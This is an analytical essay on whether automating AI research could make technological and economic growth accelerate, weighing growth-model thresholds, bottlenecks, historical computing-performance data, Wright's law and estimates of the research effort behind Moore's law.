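Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, their plain-language account, that the effect of automation rises steeply near the threshold. Automating 8 percent of tasks doubles the economy's long-run growth rate, and automating another 5 percentage points makes it explosive. Even then, the model may take many decades to reach infinity if the total is only just above 1. They also write that automating a task in hardware research matters about ten times as much as automating one in the production of goods. The weights above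 give a ratio of five for that comparison, and a ratio closer to ten for hardware research against other research.

Simulations of such models by the economist Wim Naudé and his co-authors, however, produced an explosion only under "very specific and perhaps unlikely" combinations of parameter values.

The history of chips also gives a reason to doubt the low thresholds. Engineers can't place two billion transistors by hand, so computers must long ago have taken over more than a fifth of the tasks that chip designers did in 1965, yet growth did not explode. This may be because design is only part of hardware research. Alternatively, the Cobb-Douglas assumption may be wrong, and the tasks computers took over may have come to matter less as computing became abundant.

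### Bottlenecks

Imagine a workshop in which five people make left shoes and five make right shoes. Each person makes one shoe a day, so the workshop produces five pairs. The owner then buys machines that make unlimited left shoes. All ten people switch to right shoes and output doubles to ten pairs, but another thousand machines would add nothing. Under a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, a hundred times as many left shoes would instead give ten times as many pairs, which is absurd for shoes but may be reasonable for tasks that can partly replace one another.

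Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 for shoes and 1 for Cobb-Douglas. Aghion and colleagues treat values below 1 as the natural case for research, because above 1 human researchers are not necessary at all and ordinary accumulation of machines would be enough for an explosion. If the value is 0.5 and the number of people is fixed, their equations imply that even unlimited AI labour can multiply research effort by no more than 1/(1 − f)², where f is the share of tasks that AI can do:

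| Share of research tasks AI can do | Greatest possible increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 13% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 4 times |
| 90% | 100 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times |

Automating 13 percent of tasks is enough for an explosion under Cobb-Douglas, but here it raises research effort by a third at most. The difference comes entirely from how well AI work can replace the remaining human work, which nobody has measured with any confidence for AI research.

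Davidson, Halperin and their co-authors accept that bottlenecks are important but argue that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. In the example above, the human share of tasks would have to halve every time the AI workforce quadrupled. In the shoe workshop, where no substitution is possible, it would have to halve every time the number of machines doubled. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth is faster but still exponential. It explodes only if that fraction keeps rising or AI takes over the last task.

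Some bottlenecks would remain even then. Aghion and colleagues point out that the laws of thermodynamics limit the efficiency of power plants, no matter how clever the engineer, and that output is eventually limited by whatever is essential but hard to improve. They suggest that Moore's law may be a "cautionary tale" because arithmetic became about a hundred billion times faster after the Second World War without speeding up economic growth.

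A bottleneck that rules out infinite output may still allow very fast growth. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) considers an economy in which machines can replace people in all production but land and other natural resources stay fixed. If natural resources earn 5 percent of income and technology improves at a steady rate, output grows exponentially, 20 times as fast as technology. When labour is the scarce input and capital earns a third of income, output grows only about 1.5 times as fast as technology. The review also finds that fully automating production would speed up growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, whereas automating research alone might not.

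### Forethought's three loops

The thresholds above concern partial automation. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) instead assume that AI already does all the work of improving AI, and ask whether progress would then speed up. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a note for Forethought that they describe as rough, they consider three feedback loops.

| Loop | What AI does | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
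|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, training methods and data | about 50% | – |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and the tools to make them | about 65% | about 75% |
| Chip production | Builds chips and factories, using robots | about 80% | about 90% |

For software, they draw on estimates of r from efficiency gains in computer chess (0.8), linear programming (1.1), image recognition (1.4) and automated problem solvers (3.5). After allowing for the computing that experiments require, they regard 0.5 to 2 as a reasonable range for AI. This range spans the threshold, which explains the even odds. It also makes the six-year simulation fragile, because with r_S at 0.5 and everything else unchanged, the total falls from 1.33 to 0.83 and growth does not explode.

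Their estimate for chip technology starts from the historical r of about 5. They assume that thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs, which reduces r to 3. Better chips also let a firm train more capable models, which roughly doubles r to 6, but the easiest ideas run out, which brings it back to about 4. They then lower it by an unspecified amount to allow for physical limits. The 60 percent step again assumes Cobb-Douglas. If more thinking adds little without more physical experiments, as left shoes add little without right ones, then multiplying by 0.6 reduces r too little. Jed's account of manufacturing research at Intel suggests this is the case.

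The argument for chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so r is 1 before anyone improves a design, and any improvement raises it. Scarce raw materials would lower it, but Davidson and colleagues think innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

They combine loops by adding the values of r, as the explosion condition does when every f is 1. Software and chip technology together would have an r of about 5, far above the threshold, but they still give a 25 percent chance of no acceleration because the uncertainties are correlated. If extra intelligence turns out not to speed up research much, all of the estimates are too high. The percentages are therefore judgements about whether this kind of model applies, not results of a formula. The percentages also leave out regulation and any other human decision to slow AI down, so the overall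 chance of acceleration is lower.

### Self-amplification before a visible speed-up

A loop can meet the condition for acceleration long before anyone could tell from the pace of progress. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows this with a quantity similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, the number of new infections that each infection causes:

R = χa/σ

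In this formula, a is the gain in research productivity from a small improvement in AI, and χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and deployment to reach the next system. σ (sigma) measures how quickly further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and when R is below 1, its effects fade. In the notation used above, a corresponds to λ and σ to β, so R equals χ times r, or just r if the whole gain reaches the next system.

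Near the threshold, an extra improvement grows each year at a rate of approximately

vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

where v is the current speed of progress and τ (tau) is the delay before an improvement feeds back into research. This rate passes smoothly through zero as R passes 1, so nothing dramatic happens at the threshold. With the chip figures from above (v = 0.35, σ = 0.2) and a delay of half a year, a loop with an R of 1.1 amplifies an extra improvement so slowly that it takes about a century to double. With an R of 5 it takes less than three years.

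Rapid progress is not evidence of self-amplification, because in the basic version of the model, more researchers, money or computing raise v without changing R. Even when R is above 1, more effort can't speed up the amplification indefinitely, since a gain multiplies by at most R in each development cycle.

Burtsev also simulated loops that run into a limit. He set the threshold for general AI at 50 percent of the way to the limit and the threshold for superhuman AI at 80 percent, and chose the baseline speed so that without feedback the system would reach them after 24 and 96 years. With feedback too weak for R ever to exceed 1, it reached them after 21 and 74 years. With somewhat stronger feedback, R rose a little above 1 and fell back below it well before the first threshold, but the system reached the thresholds after 13 and 25 years. So a weak loop can shorten the time to superhuman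 AI by decades, and a brief period of self-amplification can have lasting effects. Burtsev had no direct estimates of the feedback's strength and chose values to illustrate different patterns, so the specific years mean little.

He also considers several laboratories that learn from one another. If each of two laboratories has an R of 0.6 by itself and receives a boost of 0.5 from the other's improvements, each improvement leads to a total of 1.1 in the next round. The pair is then self-amplifying although neither laboratory is by itself, and measurements inside one company could miss this.

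### Estimates from human research

Most of these models treat λ and β as constants, but r must fall as a technology nears its limits. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill therefore describe accelerating growth as one part of an S-shaped curve. Their historical example is the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million. The next four doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people produced more food and better farming methods, which supported still more people. The acceleration ended in the twentieth century because richer families had fewer children, not because the world was running out of ideas for growing food. Additional output no longer led to additional people. A growth model with fixed exponents and a fixed rate of reinvestment could not have predicted this.

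The other difficulty is that economists estimated β from research done by people. Aghion and colleagues discuss two reasons why progress may get harder. One is that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can contribute. An AI that can absorb far more knowledge than a person might largely escape this problem, and its β would then be lower than the human one. The other is that researchers find the easy ideas first. Aghion and colleagues write that AI might be a better fisherman, but "it would not change what is in the pond". A single historical β combines both effects, and we can't tell from its value how much each contributes.

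λ could change as well, and in either direction. A million copies of one model may all try the same idea, which would waste more effort than a million different people would. But copies can also share results immediately and without misunderstanding. Since a closed loop accelerates only if λ exceeds β, changes of this kind could decide the outcome for software, where the estimated return is close to 1. For chips, where the estimate is about 5, they would have to be much larger.

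## Long data series on computing performance

In the growth models, when a technology supplies its own research effort and has a high return to research, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Records of computing performance go back to the nineteenth century, so one can look for this pattern in them.

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) presents data on 253 devices, from hand calculation to the personal computers of 2006. Nordhaus defined computing power as the number of times per second that a device could carry out a standard set of calculations. One unit is the power of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. Because early machines could only add, he began with addition times and then linked them to later measures that cover more of what computers do. Errors could build up across these links,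 so a colleague checked the index by running a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. By this test, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion times by Nordhaus's index.

Between 1850 and 2006, computing power grew by a factor of about two trillion, and its price fell by a factor of seven trillion. Almost all of this happened after the 1940s. The table shows the growth of computing power per dollar, adjusted for inflation and calculated from Nordhaus's estimates.

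| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 |

The pre-1945 figure is uncertain because Nordhaus had reliable data on only a dozen early devices. When he compared averages between periods instead, he got about 3 percent a year, roughly the same as productivity growth in the whole economy. The later rates also depend on the method. Academic studies of personal computers in the 1990s found prices falling by 35 to 40 percent a year, while Nordhaus found more than 50 percent, partly because a growing share of a computer's price pays for things other than computing.

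The only highly statistically significant changes in the pace of progress were accelerations around 1945 and 1985. Progress slowed between them, for reasons Nordhaus could not determine. This pattern is not what one would expect from a steadily strengthening feedback loop.

Computers designing computers can't explain much of the first acceleration, because there were hardly any computers yet. It came during a war, when engineers replaced gears and relays with vacuum tubes and governments paid for the work. Computer-aided design is a more plausible cause of the second. Moravec (1998) recalls in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that in the 1980s workstations replaced the drafting boards of chip and computer designers, and that the time needed to bring out a new generation of computers shrank from two years to less than nine months. But he also mentions the new consumer market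 and fiercer competition, either of which could have sped up progress without help from design software.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Unlike Nordhaus, who found breaks, Ray Kurzweil saw one continuous acceleration. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil 2001) treats technology as an evolutionary process with two positive feedbacks. Engineers use the methods from one stage to create the next, as with computer-aided design. And as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people devote more resources to improving it. Each approach eventually reaches its limits, but engineers then move to another. Kurzweil counted integrated circuits as the fifth approach, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors.

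Kurzweil's evidence was a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. An exponential trend would have been a straight line on this chart, but the line curved upwards. He put the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001. Kurzweil and Nordhaus agree fairly well about the 1990s. They disagree about the period before 1945, when Nordhaus found almost no progress, and about the 1970s, when he found a slowdown.

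Kurzweil also offered a model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Knowledge improves computers, and computers add to knowledge. But as Kurzweil's later appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) confirms, the solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), which has a constant doubling time. To make the doubling time shrink, he had to add a third quantity, the amount N that people spend on computation:

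dW/dt = c₂NV

Knowledge now grows at the rate c₁c₂N, which rises in step with spending. Kurzweil assumed that N grows exponentially. He thought of this as a feedback, since people spend more when computers improve, but his equation doesn't link N to V. In his model, the loop between computers and knowledge produces steady exponential growth, and rising spending makes that growth accelerate.

Kurzweil's model also fits his own data badly. According to the formula he fitted to the 49 machines, the growth rate of computing power per dollar rose by a factor of 3.4 over the twentieth century. If that rate were proportional to spending, spending would also have risen only 3.4-fold. Yet Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers made 6,700 calculators in the 1890s, and by 2000 they were selling over 100 million personal computers a year. Spending must have grown far more than the growth rate did, which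 suggests strongly diminishing returns that Kurzweil's equations leave out.

### A statistical test

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the shrinking doubling time more rigorously. They used six historical series, covering data storage, data transmission and computing speed, each measured both in absolute terms and per dollar. Five of the series start in the nineteenth century. The researchers kept only the record-setting devices and fitted a flexible curve with a shape parameter λ (unrelated to the λ of the growth models):

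log y = (1/λ) × log(1 + λ(α + βt))

As λ approaches 0, this becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero, when performance becomes infinite. In all six series λ was negative and statistically significant, so constant exponential growth was rejected in every case.

This supports Kurzweil's claim that progress accelerated over the long run, but not his account of how it accelerated. A curve of two ordinary exponentials joined at a single change of slope scored better than the flexible curve in five of the six series. Kurzweil's double exponential scored worse than the flexible curve in four. The differences were too small for Nagy and colleagues to choose among the three, and the estimated dates of infinite performance were too uncertain to be meaningful.

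The choice between these readings matters for the feedback loop because continuous acceleration would suggest a cause that keeps building on itself, whereas one change of slope could come from a single event, such as the switch to electronics. Nagy and colleagues were also wary of the second reading, because a trend that can break once can break again, and they warned that curves fitted to past data may predict the future badly. Data from the years since then provide a better test.

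### Slower progress after 2005

For decades, making transistors smaller also made them faster. In 1974, Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained how to do this without producing more heat, a principle called Dennard scaling. The power that a switching circuit uses is proportional to its capacitance, its switching frequency and the square of its voltage. If engineers shrink a transistor to 0.7 times its previous length and width, its capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7 times what they were, and it can switch about 1.4 times as often. Each transistor then uses half the power and takes up half the area, so a chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors, all of them faster, without running hotter.

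Around 2005 this stopped working. Transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off, so engineers could no longer reduce the voltage much. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink leaves the power per transistor unchanged and doubles the heat per unit of area. Designers responded by holding frequencies down and putting several processors on each chip. In Nordhaus's data the median frequency rose from 8 million cycles per second in the 1980s to 182 million in the 1990s and 1.8 billion in 2000–2006. Another tenfold increase would have brought it to 18 billion in the 2010s, but the fastest desktop processors still run at about 6 billion.

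New generations of chips also took longer to arrive. Intel said in 2015 that the interval between its manufacturing generations had lengthened from two years to about two and a half. Its next generation, planned for 2016, reached volume production in 2019, five years after the previous one.

The most recent figures are for chips that run AI systems. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the performance buyers got per dollar grew by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, which means it doubled every 1.7 years (90 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3). Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Three years is a short period, but a longer comparison gives the same doubling time. Nvidia's GB300, which reached buyers in 2025, provides about 37 times as much performance per dollar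 as the P100 did in 2016.

Kurzweil's formula gives a doubling time of about 11 months for the mid-2020s, well outside Epoch's interval. In Nordhaus's data, the doubling time was about a year between 1985 and 2006. Nordhaus tested complete computers, while Epoch uses the theoretical peak speed of the chips alone. Still, progress seems to have slowed during a period when chip designers had far more computing power than ever before. If computing power had been the main constraint on their research, progress should have sped up. A feedback loop could still have helped them, because the slowdown might have been worse without better tools.

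### Two forecasts of brain-sized computers

Kurzweil and Moravec both predicted when $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a human brain. Robot vision programs need about a billion instructions per second to do what the retina does, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large, so Moravec put the brain at 100 trillion instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to reach this in the 2020s. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second to get 20,000 trillion calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023.

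Comparing these forecasts with Epoch's data requires deciding what counts as a calculation. Epoch measures performance in bit-operations, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as eight. At the end of 2025 a dollar bought about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second. The table converts this into operations at three levels of precision.

| Precision of each operation | Operations per second for $1,000 | Compared with Moravec's target | Compared with Kurzweil's target |
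|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 175 trillion | 1.8 times the target | 114 times too low |
| 16 bits | 88 trillion | 1.1 times too low | 230 times too low |
| 32 bits | 44 trillion | 2.3 times too low | 460 times too low |

Moravec's forecast has been fairly accurate. At growth of 49 percent a year, even the 32-bit figure would reach his target in 2028. Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, had also found him close, estimating that a billion floating-point operations per second cost about $3, compared with about $1 on Moravec's graph. The comparison is somewhat generous to him, however, because he had general-purpose computers in mind and noted that a machine specialised for one task may need a tenth of the resources or less.

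Kurzweil's forecast was far too optimistic. At the current rate, $1,000 of hardware would reach his target between about 2037 and 2041, and adjusting for inflation since 2001 would make those dates less than two years earlier. The use of specialised chips doesn't excuse the error, because he explicitly assumed cheap hardware for neural network calculations. Part of the error comes from his high estimate of the brain's requirements, and the rest from his assumption that the doubling time would keep shrinking.

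His forecast for supercomputers was much better. He expected the largest to reach 20,000 trillion calculations per second by 2010, and the leading machine passed that speed in 2013. Governments can make supercomputers faster by buying more processors, but $1,000 is a fixed budget, so extra money can't make up for slower progress per dollar. Nordhaus found that the top machines improved by 87 percent a year from 1993 to 2006, faster than ordinary computers.

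These forecasts are about hardware and don't test whether hardware with the brain's computing power produces brain-like abilities. Estimates of that computing power are also very uncertain. Moravec's retrospective *Robot Predictions Evolution* gives his 1974 estimate as a trillion operations per second, a hundredth of the figure he used in 1998.

### Wright's law

So far every trend has had time on the horizontal axis, as if progress came from the passing of years. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, proposed a different explanation in 1936, when he observed that the cost of aircraft fell with experience of making them. Under Wright's law, also known as the experience curve, every doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost per unit by the same percentage:

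cost = B × x^(−w)

Here x is the total number of units ever made, B is a constant and w measures how quickly producers learn. Moore's law, applied to cost, instead gives cost = B × e^(−mt), where t is time and m is the rate of decline.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared Wright's law, Moore's law and several other laws on 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy, computer hardware and beer. For each year in the data, it fitted every law to the earlier years only, forecast the later costs, and measured the error. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was almost as good.

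An argument made by the economist Devendra Sahal in 1979 explains the similarity between Moore's law and Wright's law. If cumulative production grows exponentially, so that x = A × e^(gt), then t = ln(x/A)/g. Substituting this into Moore's law gives Wright's law, with w = m/g. Production grew roughly exponentially in almost all of the 62 technologies, and the measured values of w were close to m/g.

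AI chips make a convenient example. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, a 2.5-fold increase per year. If cumulative sales grow at the same rate while the price of performance falls by a factor of 1.49 each year, w is ln 1.49 / ln 2.5, or about 0.43. Each doubling of cumulative sales then lowers the price by about 26 percent. Starting from a price of 100, both laws give these figures:

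| Year | Cumulative computing power sold | Price under Moore's law | Price under Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 16 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 100 | 14 | 14 |

No amount of data of this kind would be enough to distinguish the two laws, because their predictions differ only if sales depart from the exponential trend. If annual sales stayed flat from year 0, cumulative sales would only quadruple in five years, and the price would fall to 55 under Wright's law but still to 14 under Moore's. If sales grew twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, the price would fall to about 2 under Wright's law and still to 14 under Moore's. Nagy and colleagues noted that their database contained too few cases in which production did not grow exponentially to distinguish the laws.

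Yudkowsky faced the same ambiguity when he assumed that chips improve with engineers' work rather than with calendar time. Wright's law gives this assumption some support, but cumulative production is only a proxy for work, and a company can increase production by spending more. In Epoch's figures, better performance per dollar accounts for less than half of the growth in computing power sold, measured on a logarithmic scale, and buyers' growing budgets account for the rest.

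The 2013 data also weaken the case for linking exponential growth to feedback. Beer and offshore gas pipelines became cheaper at a roughly exponential rate, although more slowly than computers. Exponential improvement is therefore common even in technologies that, like beer, contribute little or nothing to their own development.

### Felten's argument from Moore's law

The computer scientist Edward Felten used the history of computing to argue against an intelligence explosion. In a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, he called Moore's law the best historical analogy for growth in machine intelligence. Computing power had grown by about 60 percent a year, or roughly ten-billion-fold in total. He argued that this mattered a great deal but did not fundamentally change human existence, because turning computing power into things that people value, such as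 better health, brings sharply diminishing returns. Felten also pointed out that exponential growth can be slow, as in a savings account that pays 1 percent interest.

Felten's example from AI was chess. From the 1980s to the 2010s, the hardware and algorithms behind chess programs both improved exponentially, but the programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in a nearly straight line. Designing better machines might be similar. If intelligence improves at a rate proportional only to its own logarithm, then after time T it grows like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. Felten found this plausible, though he acknowledged that nobody knows.

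Whether progress in the chess example looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. A player who is 100 Elo points stronger should win about 64 percent of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. Another 100 points raises the odds to about 3.2 to 1. Progress that is linear in Elo points is therefore exponential in the odds of winning. Neither scale measures how much faster a more intelligent machine would do research, which is what matters for the feedback loop.

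Felten's use of Moore's law has a different weakness. He took faster-than-exponential growth to be impossible because growth can't become infinite. But Kurzweil's double exponential grows faster than any exponential and is still finite at every date, and the 2011 study by Nagy and colleagues found faster-than-exponential growth in all six of its series. Felten has a stronger argument when he says that those who expect an explosion must explain why research would not bring diminishing returns. A long period of exponential growth under human engineers does not settle this, since it does not show what would happen if the technology did the engineering.

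### Different causes behind the same curve

A constant doubling time, however long it lasts, is compatible with a self-sustaining loop, a growing research effort or any mixture of the two. The difference between these explanations would show only if companies stopped increasing their research. Progress would then continue at the same rate if it were fully self-sustaining, but slow down if it depended even partly on growing research.

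Doubling times can shorten because of a strong feedback loop or because spending grows faster than before. Progress can also slow despite a feedback loop if the loop's benefits are too small to offset harder physics. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how much research went into each doubling, and in the chip industry that amount rose steeply.

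## Estimates of how much research Moore's law required

The most widely used estimate of the research behind Moore's law comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared the progress of chips between 1971 and 2014 with the research that firms did to achieve it. It found that doubling chip density on schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers at the end of the period as in the early 1970s. The values of β in the growth models above, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the whole economy, come from this study. Those models use a 1995 equation by Charles Jones, who co-wrote the study.

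### Measuring output and effort

To measure output, the economists assumed that Moore's law held throughout the period, with constant growth of about 35 percent a year. All of the change they found in the chip industry therefore comes from changes in research input, and their estimates don't capture uneven progress of the kind Nordhaus found in computing power. The blog Nintil calls their general approach optimistic because it assumes that progress continues as usual and considers only how much research that requires.

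"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by adding up the research and development spending of Intel, Texas Instruments and more than two dozen other chip firms and makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, then dividing the total by the wage of highly skilled workers. If spending rises tenfold and wages double, for example, research effort rises fivefold. The "number of researchers" in the paper's summary is therefore the number that the money could have hired, not a head count. It includes money spent on laboratory equipment and test wafers.

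"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by research effort. It holds the growth rate constant while effort rises about 18-fold, so research productivity falls to about one eighteenth of its 1971 level. That is a decline of 6.8 percent a year, which halves research productivity roughly every ten years. The paper's most conservative alternative measure of research spending still gives an eightfold fall.

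"Productivity" here means percentage growth per researcher. In absolute terms, chip researchers became far more productive. Twenty-one and a half doublings multiply the number of components on a chip by about three million, so each researcher in 2014 was adding over 160,000 times as many components per year as one in 1971. The percentage measure is still more useful for working out what it takes to keep growth exponential.

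### From two growth rates to β

If doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress (λ = 1), the growth equation becomes g = L/A^β. Research productivity, g/L, is then A^(−β), so it falls by β percent whenever the technology improves by one percent. So β equals the yearly decline in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of the technology. For chips this is 6.8/35, or about 0.2.

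The table makes the same comparison for the whole US economy and for the study's agricultural cases. The last column gives 2^β, the factor by which research effort must rise after each doubling of the technology to keep the growth rate unchanged.

| Case | Yearly fall in research productivity | Yearly growth of the technology | β | Effort needed after one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 6.8% | 35% | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
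| Whole economy | 5.1% | 1.65% | 3.1 | 8.6 times |
| Agriculture, US research | 3.7% | 1.7% | 2.2 | 4.6 times |
| Agriculture, worldwide research | 5.5% | 1.7% | 3.3 | 9.8 times |
| Corn yields, seed and crop-protection research | 6.2% | 1.4% | 4.5 | 23 times |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 9.9% | 1.4% | 7.2 | 147 times |

Research productivity fell faster each year in chips than in the economy as a whole, which puts chips near the bottom of the table. But chips also improved about 20 times as fast, so productivity fell much less per doubling, and by that measure chips rank at the top. Research effort had to rise by only 15 percent in the two years that chips took to double. The economy needed about four decades to double its technology, and keeping up that pace would then have taken almost nine times the effort.

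Drugs are harder to fit into this scheme because the usual measure of output is a count of new drugs, which is not the level of any technology and so doesn't give a comparable β. In the study's figures, research effort rose about ninefold between 1970 and 2015, and the number of new drugs per unit of effort fell about fivefold. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) reports that a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Drug research thus lost productivity about as fast as chip research, but medicine did not improve a millionfold as chips did.

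### Chip progress with research frozen at its 1971 level

The estimate of β makes it possible to ask how much of Moore's law would have happened without the additional researchers. If the industry had kept research effort at its 1971 level for 43 years, the growth equation gives

A/A₀ = (1 + 0.2 × 0.35 × 43)^(1/0.2) = 4.01⁵ ≈ 1,000

So chips would have improved about a thousandfold, compared with about three millionfold in reality. The first doubling would have taken 2.1 years and the tenth 7.4 years. By 2014 growth would have slowed from 35 percent a year to about 9 percent, and chips would have reached the density the real industry reached around 1991. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. A thousand times as many is 2.3 million, which is between the transistor counts of Intel's 486 processor of 1989 and its Pentium of 1993.

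The growth in research effort therefore accounts for a factor of about 3,000, or 11.5 of the 21.5 doublings. In this model, the other ten would have happened without that growth, but the steady pace of Moore's law depended entirely on it.

### Two readings of the same numbers

The philosopher David Thorstad uses the study to argue against the "singularity hypothesis", the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Like Aghion and colleagues, he compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy catches come first. He considers Moore's law a prime example, because only "astronomical increases" in labour and capital kept it going while research productivity fell 18-fold. He also cites agriculture, where developed countries raised research spending by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991 while growth in crop yields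 dropped by 15 percent, which implies that growth per unit of research fell by almost half.

He grants that AI researchers might partly escape the problem, because AI systems are good at handling large amounts of existing knowledge. But he argues that running out of easy ideas "is a feature of problems, not agents", so replacing human researchers with AI would not prevent it. A small decline in research productivity might not matter much for modest improvements, he writes, but it would compound into a large one over many cycles of self-improvement.

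Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill draw the opposite conclusion from the same β of 0.2. By their measure, it implies a return to research of about five, so they treat hardware as a promising candidate for accelerating growth if AI systems take over the research.

Both sides have read the study correctly but disagree about where the additional research effort would come from. With a β of 0.2, keeping the same growth rate is four times as hard after ten doublings and 16 times as hard after twenty. If the number of researchers is fixed, growth slows accordingly, as Thorstad says. But if the researchers are software running on the chips, ten doublings of chip performance also multiply the research workforce by about a thousand, and twenty by about a million, so the workforce grows much faster than the difficulty.

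Diminishing returns are therefore not enough to establish Thorstad's conclusion. Research difficulty must also rise faster than the growing workforce can offset, which means β must be greater than λ. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for the singularity hypothesis already include falling research productivity, but he does not estimate whether it falls fast enough. In the case of chips, his own point about problems and agents can be used against his conclusion. If the difficulty comes from the problem rather than the agent, machine researchers would face roughly the same low β of 0.2 that human engineers did.

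The optimistic reading is also incomplete. The historical figure reflects what happened when firms increased researchers, laboratories and equipment together, but software can replace only the researchers' thinking. Chips are only one input to AI, and their low β is weak evidence of how quickly ideas for better training methods run out. Thorstad's argument is also about the intelligence of AI systems rather than chip density. His case is stronger for software, where estimated returns are close to the threshold.

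### Whose research counts

The eightfold and eighteenfold estimates both depend on which research is included. The study counts research by equipment manufacturers as well as chip makers, but chips also rely on physics and materials science from universities and government laboratories. If this outside research grew more slowly than company research, total effort rose less than 18-fold. For example, if outside research was as large as company research in 1971 and never grew, total effort would have risen from 2 units to 19, or 9.5-fold, and β would fall to 0.15. If outside research grew faster than company research, β would be higher.

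Chip companies also do research for purposes other than increasing component density. By 2014, they were working on lower power consumption, graphics, mobile phones and many other products that hardly existed in 1971. Counting all of their research as work on density overstates the rise in effort behind Moore's law. If nearly all of the spending in 1971 went toward density but half of it in 2014 went toward other purposes, the relevant effort rose only ninefold.

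Accounting for better computers pushes the estimate the other way. The study uses wages to convert research spending into a number of researchers, which misses that a dollar bought vastly more computing in 2014 than in 1971. As an illustration, suppose computing has a weight of 5 percent in a Cobb-Douglas function for chip research, and the computing that each dollar buys improved three millionfold, as component density did. Effective research effort would then grow by another factor of about 2.1, rising 38-fold rather than 18-fold, and the return to research would fall from about 5.2 to 4.1. In this example, part of the apparent return to people's research came from the better computers they used.

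The next table shows how much such corrections could matter, assuming that λ is 1 and that chips improved by a factor of three million over the 43 years. The eightfold and eighteenfold rows use the study's estimates, and the others are hypothetical.

| Rise in research effort, 1971–2014 | β | Return to research (r) | Improvement if effort had stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 0.14 | 7.2 | 3,200 times |
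| 18 times | 0.19 | 5.2 | 1,100 times |
| 100 times | 0.31 | 3.2 | 260 times |
| 1,000 times | 0.46 | 2.2 | 86 times |
| 3 million times | 1.0 | 1.0 | 16 times |

For the historical return to be as low as 1, research effort would have to have risen as much as the chips improved, about three millionfold. Research omitted from the data could not plausibly account for that large a rise. The figure of five is quite uncertain because of the data on effort, but density almost certainly grew faster than the research behind it.

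### What counts as progress

The choice of output measure is a more serious problem. When Bloom and his co-authors measured output by total factor productivity in the semiconductor industry instead of component density, they got a β of 0.4. This is still low, but it halves the return to research to about 2.5.

More generally, suppose a chip's useful output is its number of components raised to some power k. Useful output then grows k times as fast as density, while research productivity still falls by 6.8 percent a year, so β becomes 0.2/k and the return to research becomes 5k. If useful output grows only as the cube root of the number of components, k is 1/3 and the return is 1.7. If k is 1/5, the return is 1.

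In a loop where chips run the researchers, the relevant output is research. Twice as many components may let a data centre run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, in which case k is close to 1. But after about 2005 designers could no longer raise clock speeds much, and some of the added components went into features that a given program cannot use. Memory and communication between chips may also improve more slowly than component counts. The historical estimate doesn't determine k for this loop, because economists calculated it for chips that people used for everything from payrolls to video games.

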